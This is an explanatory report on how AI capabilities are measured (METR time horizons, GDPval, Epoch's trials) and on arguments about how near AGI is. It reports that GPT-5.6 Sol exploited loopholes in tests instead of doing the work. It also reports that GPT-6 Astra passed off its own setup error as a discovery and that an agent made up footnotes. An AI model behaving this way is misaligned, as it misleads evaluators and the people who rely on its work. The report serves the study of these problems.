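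By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won or tied 74% of its comparisons on GDPval, according to Brand and Burnham. Experts preferred the model's work in 60% of comparisons, preferred the professional's in 26% and rated the two equal in 14%. In the same month, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 4%. GPT-5.2 Pro is now several generations old, and GDPval has little room left to distinguish December's models.

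### Why the two results differ

GDPval is easier partly because its prompts contain everything the model needs, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants, which files are current and whom to ask. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of this context, the models did worse. GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on unwritten know-how, personal data, specialised in-house software or talking to other people.

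However, missing context can't explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, because those projects also come with all the necessary information. The scores are low mainly because of what the AI has to produce. Most GDPval results are documents, spreadsheets and slides, which a model can create by writing text or code. Designing a ring or making an animation requires skill with visual software and the ability to judge how the result looks. The models did no worse on the index's longer projects, so length doesn't seem to explain the low scores, even though freelance projects take longer than GDPval tasks.

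If handling visual software is the main obstacle, the automation rate could rise quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. The company's previous model scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Better computer use would help a model operate a 3D program, but not necessarily notice design flaws such as cheap-looking prongs.

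*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about context because its material is messier than GDPval's, though both use mostly documents and data. In GDPval, for example, a reporter turns a packet of sources into an article. In JobBench, the reporter has to compare several years of water-quality data with official guidance, work out where pollution exceeded the limits and identify the communities most at risk. Some JobBench files contradict each other.

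The best system, Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's coding agent, scored 45.9% on the main set of JobBench tasks, when scores on GDPval were above 70%. Part of that gap comes from stricter marking. JobBench groups its criteria into chains, and a system gets credit for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it. If its errors were independent, a system that meets each criterion 90% of the time would complete a chain of five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The messier work in the main set also seems to account for part of the gap, because models did better on an easier set of JobBench tasks that is marked the same way but needs less reasoning and no web research.

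### Epoch AI's trials on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work. Its *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a small first attempt in February, when the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks. They failed at all three. An interactive website for an economic model worked but gave wrong predictions. An article still had so many small faults after about forty comments that Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch.

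The third task, which should have been the easiest for a machine, was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter. This tedious work takes Ho about two hours. One agent could not copy the whole text and began reading it from the screen, one screenshot at a time. Another copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point, its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers. Ho estimated a 5% to 10% chance of success on each task by the end of 2026, and expected the chances to reach 50% at dates between late 2027 and early 2029.

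Epoch ran a larger trial in October. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and experiment planning. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

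The graders used a rubric listing the requirements Epoch would expect an employee's work to meet. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to use judgment or pick up a style from examples. Fable 5.1 was given many samples of Epoch's charts but still produced one too cluttered to read easily, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

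In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor when analysing a data centre.

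The most revealing error came from GPT-6 Astra in the October trial. While running a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set too low a limit on how much text each could produce, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities. A careful researcher would first have checked whether the experiment's setup had caused them.

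In November's research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Such a model may not improve much by checking its own work, because it can't identify the flaws. The Center for AI Safety had the same problem with overoptimistic agents, so it added a separate critic.

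Epoch's evidence is realistic but narrow. It covers a few tasks at one small organisation, whose staff also set the standard for good work. That standard may be demanding for a first attempt, since human employees revise their drafts after colleagues comment. Ho's article shows that comments don't always fix a draft, but the models available in February were much weaker.

Even so, the trials are strong evidence that AI does not yet meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI. The definition covers every office occupation, including the kind of research Epoch does, and no model reached even the standard of an ordinary employee on the tasks tested.

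### Why 65% of a rubric is not 65% of the way

A rubric score measures how many requirements a model meets, but the unmet ones may take most of the work. For example, an AI's research report that meets 13 of 20 requirements scores 65%, and the editor still can't publish it. Fixing the seven faults might take half an hour if they are missing labels and clumsy sentences. But if one of them is a badly designed experiment, the editor has to start again, however good the other parts are.

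The unmet requirements are also likely to be the hardest. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run. Progress from 65% to 100% could therefore take much longer than it would if scores kept rising at their earlier rate.

The same threshold can also make automation advance suddenly. If a model has one serious fault left in each of ten tasks and a new version removes those faults, all ten tasks become automatable at once, though the average score rises only a little. Epoch saw this happen with one task, making basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, so Epoch dropped the task from the trial and now partly automates it. A low count of fully automated tasks is therefore a poor guide to how many more a small improvement would automate.

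Work that fails the standard can still be useful. Suppose an expert needs H hours to do a task alone and R hours to check an AI's attempt, and the attempt is good enough with probability p. If the expert tries the AI first and does the whole task alone when it fails, the average time is:

expected time = R + (1 − p) × H

This saves time whenever p × H is greater than R. With GDPval's early figures of seven hours per task and a 47.6% success rate, and an hour for checking, the expected time is 1 + 0.524 × 7, or about 4.7 hours instead of seven. Even with Fable 5's 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, the method would save time on an average 29-hour project if checking took less than about 4.6 hours. The calculation assumes the expert catches every bad result, which the fake bathroom makes doubtful. It also leaves out what the AI costs.

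### A task and a job

In all these trials, somebody else decided what needed doing. A worker also has to notice that a report is needed, find out who will read it, remember what the boss disliked last time and drop the work when priorities change. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even an AI with full marks on tests like GDPval would change jobs more than eliminate them. Workers would spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do.

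Automating one part of a job can also expose another part that nobody had thought of as difficult. Ho gives the example of Epoch's podcast. If an AI wrote better questions than the staff, the quality of an episode would depend more on understanding the guest's answers and asking good follow-up questions. Epoch AI calls this a shifting bottleneck. Forecasts based on a list of today's tasks are too optimistic about automation because the list leaves out whatever becomes important next.

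ORGWorld, a newer test, simulates whole working days. Models have to handle changing responsibilities over nine simulated hours and follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. If failures were independent from day to day, Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a working week only about 16% of the time (0.696⁵). A simulated office is tidier than a real one, but the result suggests that the best model can now do much of a routine day's work and that reliability remains a serious problem.

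### Physical work

None of these trials requires physical work. Patwardhan and colleagues left manual work out of GDPval and counted an occupation as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency, were digital. Up to 40% of the work in a GDPval occupation can therefore be physical. For example, software might write an excellent letter about a leak for a property manager, but a person still has to inspect the ceiling.

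Most definitions of AGI ignore this gap. A system could meet the definitions from Google DeepMind, Hendrycks and colleagues, the Forecasting Research Institute or Mollick without being able to open a door.

Taken literally, Chollet's definition differs because it includes physical skills that humans can acquire, such as carpentry and changing a nappy. The ARC-AGI-3 games require only key presses and clicks, so a perfect score on them is not evidence of physical skill. Chollet's own example of a robot that can make coffee in any kitchen would be a better test, because the robot would have to find the cups, work out an unfamiliar machine and recover from spills.

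Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest models made substantial progress on pre-release robotics evaluations. This makes it riskier to assume that physical skill will stay far behind office work. But progress on an evaluation is weak evidence of human-level flexibility unless the robot also succeeds in unfamiliar places without a person there to fix problems.

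## Measured trends in capability and what extrapolating them shows

Testers retire a test once models master it, so scores from different years are hard to compare. To address this, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by how long a person would need for the tasks they can complete. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index. Both measures have risen since 2023, and the rise has sped up. The case for extrapolating these trends to AGI depends largely on whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for machines.

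### How METR derives a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. This gives a single slow worker less influence than an ordinary average would. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates its length.

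A model then attempts each of about 230 tasks, usually six to eight times, and METR records each attempt as a pass or a fail. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate p:

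horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. For 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4, and 3.1 ÷ 16 is 0.194, so the exponent 1/β is about 1.18. For 99%, the term in brackets is 1/99, and 16 × (1/99)^1.18 is about 0.07 hours, or 4 minutes. On this curve, a model that completes two days' work half the time would still fail one in a hundred four-minute tasks, and the 99% horizon matters more for work that needs high reliability, such as payroll.

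METR does not publish 99% horizons. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring them would require many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and time, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. The curve also fits poorly for very short tasks, because models occasionally fail ones that should be trivial. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at a similar pace, so METR expects horizons at higher reliability to do the same.

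A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than that. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always passed roughly a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

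### How fast the horizon has grown

The first study found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grown about 3.3-fold each year. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the tasks and doubled the number that take eight hours or more. The table compares the doubling times on the two sets of tasks and the yearly growth they imply.

| Period starting | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
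|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (3.6 times a year) | 196 days (3.6 times a year) |
| 2023 | 165 days (4.6 times) | 131 days (6.9 times) |
| 2024 | 109 days (10 times) | 89 days (17 times) |

Both sets of tasks show faster growth in recent years, so the speed-up doesn't come only from the revision. But the revision made the speed-up look larger, because it lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR says the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two columns measure slightly different things.

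People who relied on the long-run trend soon found it too slow. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, while the older trend implied less than 20. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too conservative.

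By then METR was running out of hard tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range equal to about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. The model solved 14 of 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least sometimes, according to Cotra's post, so there were few failures from which to estimate its limit.

Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on those tasks. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had just reached that range and that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited loopholes in the tests instead of doing the work. METR (2026) estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR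 regarded none of the three as a robust measurement.

METR published its newest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays reporting by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is growth of about ten times a year.

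Small differences in the doubling time lead to very different forecasts over several years. Going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year takes 5.6 doublings, which is about 16 months at the fastest rate in the table and more than three years at one doubling every seven months. METR chose an exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential, so a good fit so far can't show where growth will stop.

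### One scale for many tests

Time horizons are measured mainly on software tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on a wider range of tests, but few of them are useful for comparing GPT-4 with Claude Fable 5. Tests that challenged GPT-4 are too easy for Fable 5, and GPT-4 would score close to zero on many that challenge Fable 5.

Epoch AI's solution is item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers. It estimates a capability for each model together with a difficulty and a slope for each test, choosing the values that best reproduce the scores:

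expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model should score 50% on a test whose difficulty equals the model's capability. Results from models that have taken two tests show how difficult the tests are relative to each other. If the models that score 90% on test A score only 50% on test B, then B is harder, and a model that has taken only B can be compared with one that has taken only A. The scale is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

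Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The best models without such reasoning had improved by 6 points a year. Progress from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to GPT-5's takes about 17 months at the faster rate and 40 months at the slower rate. Some of the gain came immediately, as o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored about four points higher than the best non-reasoning model released that month.

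The index therefore supports METR's finding of faster progress with evidence from outside METR's tasks. It doesn't measure how much more useful a model has become. A ten-point gain means the same change in the odds of success on a given test anywhere on the scale, but one such gain might matter far more or far less to an employer than the one before it. Hong found that even the two models that top the index missed the standard Epoch sets for its own employees.

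Progress may have sped up again since late 2025. METR examined internal data at Anthropic and concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range, measured on Epoch AI's index, was roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

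Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by 22 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which is 1.7 times as fast. If the second period ends instead with Claude Opus 5 in July, which scored slightly lower than Fable 5, the ratio is 1.4. The scores suggest that Anthropic's progress accelerated, but the size of the acceleration is uncertain.

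### How reliable the human times are

In the January revision, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and researchers estimated the rest. In an analysis of its own errors, METR found that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, and that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three.

Errors of this size tend to inflate the best models' time horizons. Some tasks are listed among the longest only because someone overestimated how long they take, and a model that solves an "18-hour" task that really takes eight hours gets too much credit. METR's rough correction would cut the top models' 50% time horizons by about 30%, though the right cut could be as small as zero or as large as 60%.

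The shape of the fitted curve also makes the 50% horizon a poor guide to small differences between models, because the horizon can fall when a model does better. METR's analyst recalculated Opus 4.6's results as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on short tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed the 50% line earlier. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

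These problems affect the growth rate much less than the individual horizons. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double too, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that grows with task length would affect the trend. For instance, if METR's fastest workers got the hardest tasks, their times would make those tasks look too short, and true growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

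Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes a broader criticism, calling the tasks contrived and the human testers a very small, biased sample of METR's peers. METR describes its testers as skilled professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, mostly from highly ranked universities, which answers only part of this criticism. METR also acknowledges that they start each task without prior context, so their times resemble those of a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. An eight-hour horizon therefore represents much less than a day's work by an established employee.

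### Whether longer tasks are harder

All of this assumes that the time a task takes humans measures its difficulty for a machine. That relationship is uneven even on METR's own tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated it from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models passed through this easier range between 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was under 4 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour. Some of the fast growth measured since 2023 may reflect how little difficulty rises in that range.

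On the Remote Labor Index, however, models' success rate does not fall as tasks take freelancers longer. If anything, it rises slightly, so the Center for AI Safety declined to calculate time horizons from the benchmark. Models still fail at transcribing a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but they finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

The largest study of the question, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), found something in between. A team at MIT tested 41 language models on more than 6,000 kinds of work task from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. GPT-4 had first screened out tasks where a language model would save less than 10% of a worker's time, which removed purely physical work. People with experience of each job then rated the results from 1 to 9, with 7 meaning that a manager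 could use the work without edits. The paper's April version drew on more than 17,000 evaluations, and the July version on more than 60,000.

Across all the models, 60% of results were usable as delivered, and 27% were better than an average worker's. Success fell only slightly with task length, from 60% to about 53% for a task ten times as long. On the METR-style curve in the earlier example, the same increase would cut it from 60% to about 18%. The MIT team calls the steep pattern a "crashing wave", because each improvement suddenly brings a band of longer tasks within reach, and the flat one a "rising tide", because tasks of every length improve together. In about half of the occupational groups, the team found no statistically significant decline with length.

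When success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, time horizons are almost meaningless. On the study's pooled curve, the 50% horizon is about 100 hours and the 80% horizon is about three seconds, even though the models produced usable work on roughly 57% of ten-hour tasks. Doubling times are also hard to interpret. The July estimate of 2.7 months is shorter than METR's, but doubling a task's length lowers success by only about two percentage points, and success rates rose by 8 to 10 points a year. With fewer evaluations, Mertens and colleagues had estimated a doubling time of 3.8 months but almost the same yearly gain.

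If that pace continued, the models would produce minimally sufficient work on 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues treat this as an upper bound, since growth in computing power or improvement in methods may slow. But the newest models they tested date from 2025, so the study can't show whether progress has sped up since then. The ratings are also opinions about what a hypothetical manager would accept, and raters could miss a mistake that appears only when somebody uses the work.

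METR's definition of a task explains part of the disagreement. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could divide them up. Its long tasks are meant to be made of dependent steps, such as debugging a system where each repair exposes a new fault. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from an error, it completes a 10-step task 90% of the time and a 100-step task only 37% of the time. A long report may take a person all day only because there is a lot to type, in which case the length adds little difficulty. The time a person needs is therefore a reasonable measure of difficulty for software work made of dependent steps, but a bad one for office work in general.

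### From test results to everyday work

METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a program checks the answers. In follow-up work, METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead. On SWE-bench, a test built from real software bugs, human maintainers rejected half of the fixes that had passed the tests, mostly because of poor code quality and broken conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

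Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark trends with data OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs in their own research. For the same models, 80% horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's estimate for the best model available on 1 September was 26.7 hours, while the companies' figures work out at about 12 and 9 minutes. The gap also widened between June and October.

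Naam's ratios are probably exaggerated. The benchmark horizons he uses are inferred from Epoch AI's index, and some are beyond the range that METR could measure reliably. Some real requests may also be impossible to fulfil, an objection Naam discusses. And if success on everyday work declines as slowly with task length as the MIT team found, a model with an 80% horizon of a few minutes could still do a good deal of much longer work. Still, the companies' own records are evidence against the idea that a model with a day-long benchmark horizon can reliably take over a day of a researcher's work.

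### What software trends imply for flexibility

A time horizon measures skill at a familiar kind of work and can be a very poor guide to general flexibility. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, the longest METR had published, but scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness may explain some of that failure. The low score was also a poor guide to how soon models would improve. Within six months, another model scored 62.7% in the same harness. The steady software trend had given no sign of such a jump.

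In response to the criticism that its measurements are too narrow, METR says it has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though at very different levels. If that pattern holds everywhere, AI will mostly just reach the same ability later in some fields than in others. A field where horizons are 100 times shorter than in software, but double every 131 days, would reach software's present level in about two and a half years. The argument fails for any field where growth is much slower, and there is reason to expect some such fields. For example, developers have trouble using reinforcement learning to teach models to choose good research directions, because nobody can quickly check whether a choice was good.

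METR's November update included two tasks of this kind. Models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Results from two tasks at a single date aren't enough to tell whether judgment lags behind coding by a fixed interval or is falling further behind. That matters more for the date of AGI than the exact doubling time in software, because under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, the slowest field would determine when AGI arrives.

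## Theoretical arguments that AGI is near or distant

A trend line doesn't explain why progress should continue, or why AI's judgment should ever catch up with its coding. Theoretical arguments are attempts to explain this. People who expect AGI soon point to what drives progress, including AI that speeds up its own development. People who think AGI is distant argue that current methods lack something essential, or that a shortage of money or chips, or a mathematical limit, will stop progress first.

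### Growing inputs

Models get better when developers use more computation in training, more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer, and better algorithms. All four are still advancing quickly. Some argue that if this continues, models will improve until they match people at everything.

There is good evidence that training language models with more computation improves them. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next piece of text, falls as a power of training computation, with an exponent of about 0.05. Ten times as much computation therefore cuts the loss by about 11% (1 − 10^−0.05). Developers must keep multiplying computation to make steady gains, and Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that they had been increasing it four- to fivefold a year.

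Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress, or methods that achieve the same capability with less computation. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outside estimates were typically too high. Some of this progress comes from better data. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, describes a study he funded that compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. The study found that data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than model design did, mainly because researchers had learned to filter text better and generate useful synthetic text.

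Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning improve models considerably beyond what pretraining achieves. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its early reasoning model o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, but Anthropic's internal capability index puts them at 127 and 142.5, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates the effect for models that anyone can download. Among models that predict text equally well, scores on Epoch's index still rose about half as fast as the best open models' scores (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%).

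Progress in pretraining also seems to have sped up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of the company's own code that it keeps out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. But the data cover only 13 models, and OpenAI could have lowered this loss by getting better at training on code, without improving as much elsewhere.

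The argument is weakest at its last step. Growing inputs are a reason to expect better models, but nobody knows how much input human-level flexibility requires. Admittedly, people who predicted that progress would stall have a poor record. *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, recalls headlines in 2022 about deep learning hitting a wall, which appeared shortly before ChatGPT. Two years later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on OpenAI's trouble with scaling up pretraining on the day the company unveiled its o3 model. These episodes are a reason to be wary of predicting a stall, but they don't show how far machine learning is from human-level flexibility.

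### AI that speeds up AI research

The other argument for a near date is that if AI can do much of the work of AI research, better AI will produce still better AI sooner, and the remaining distance will matter less. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a METR pilot study, mentions economic models in which this feedback compresses many years of progress into months. Researchers call the extreme case a software-only singularity, because it would happen with a roughly fixed stock of chips.

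A simple model shows what the extreme case requires. Let T be the time it takes to double the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much ability it gets from given chips. Each doubling has two effects. The improved AI makes research *a* times as fast. But researchers have now used up the easier discoveries, so the next doubling takes *d* times as much work. Therefore:

next doubling time = T × (d ÷ a)

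Suppose the first doubling takes six months. The table shows how many months each doubling takes when research speeds up more than it gets harder, and when the reverse is true.

| Doubling | a = 1.5, d = 1.2 | a = 1.2, d = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| Third | 3.8 | 9.4 |
| Fourth | 3.1 | 11.7 |
| Fifth | 2.5 | 14.6 |
| Total | 20 | 49 |

In the middle column, ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take only 27 months. The model would fit infinitely many doublings into 30 months, so something outside it, such as a physical limit, would have to end the process. In the right-hand column, each doubling takes longer than the last. AI still helps greatly, since without it (a = 1) the same five doublings would take 79 months. The loop accelerates only if *a* is greater than *d*. If they are equal, software improves at a steady exponential rate.

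Bottlenecks can keep *a* small. If researchers spend half their time writing code and AI reduces that time to nothing, research becomes at most twice as fast until AI takes over the other half too. Experiments also need chips, and an AI researcher that thinks ten times as fast as a person still has to wait for a training run to finish.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on the loop comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic, which estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computation, staffing and AI use.

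In the main measurement, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when every developer's models are included. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for this lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

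*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. If the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Even the evidence METR did see often had several plausible interpretations.

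METR's result is good evidence that the model's *a* is above 1, at least for well-specified work. It can't show that *a* is greater than *d*, because the stock of chips was not fixed and a single year of doubled pace is too little to distinguish a self-reinforcing loop from a one-time boost.

The companies' own figures support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers by AI use went from about $1,000 worth of AI coding a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. But spending measures how much AI the researchers use, not how much it helps them. Surveying them isn't reliable either. METR (2026) judged in May that an Anthropic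 staff survey was little evidence about risk, partly because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. By February 2026, newer models probably did speed programmers up, according to METR (2026).

Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it fully by the end of that year. This assumes that the last tasks will be as easy to automate as the first. Epoch AI's October trial gives a reason to doubt that, since AI could not yet automate the group's research. In the trial, GPT-6 Astra mistook a fault in its own setup for a discovery. An AI that makes such mistakes can greatly speed up a human team and still be unable to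 replace it.

### Lasting learning and the need for data

Many people who think AGI is distant argue from how models learn. A person improves at a job for years from modest experience, while a model's weights stay fixed once training ends, and training takes vastly more text than any person reads. If human-level flexibility requires continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after training without losing earlier skills, then today's models don't have that flexibility and larger versions won't either.

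If a model is retrained after every working day, learning this month's tax rules can damage its knowledge of something else, because the same weights store both. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers mostly avoid it by leaving the weights alone and having the harness save notes, and GPT-6 Astra's notes on unfamiliar games show how well this can work within a single task. Notes work less well when the knowledge is hard to put into words, such as an editor's sense of what a particular magazine would print. Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, still thinks the lack of basic learning abilities makes current models worse workers, and observes that a system able to solve a Millennium Prize problem can't do his video editor's job.

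The gap in data between language models and children looks enormous. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on as much language as a child gets, estimate that a 13-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million words. Llama 3's training data was more than 100,000 times as large.

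The comparison changes if it includes what children see. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves carried roughly 10^15 bytes. That is about 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model. But the byte count overstates the child's advantage, because one second of vision is much like the next, and children who are born blind also learn to talk. It is fairer to reply that a language model's text teaches it law, Portuguese and organic chemistry, which a child doesn't learn. Once pretraining is over, the model may need only a little experience to learn something new, as it does in ARC-AGI-3.

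How much the gap matters depends on the definition of AGI. Under a job-based definition, inefficient learning is acceptable wherever there is enough data, and a system trained once can be copied millions of times. The gap matters much more for jobs that depend on knowledge nobody has written down. Under Chollet's definition, inefficient learning disqualifies a system, however much data is available.

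### Work that no program can check

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A program can check a proof or a piece of code in seconds, but it takes years to tell whether a company chose the right strategy. If reinforcement learning is the main source of new abilities, and most work is more like choosing a strategy than writing a proof, then models will improve quickly in mathematics and coding and slowly everywhere else.

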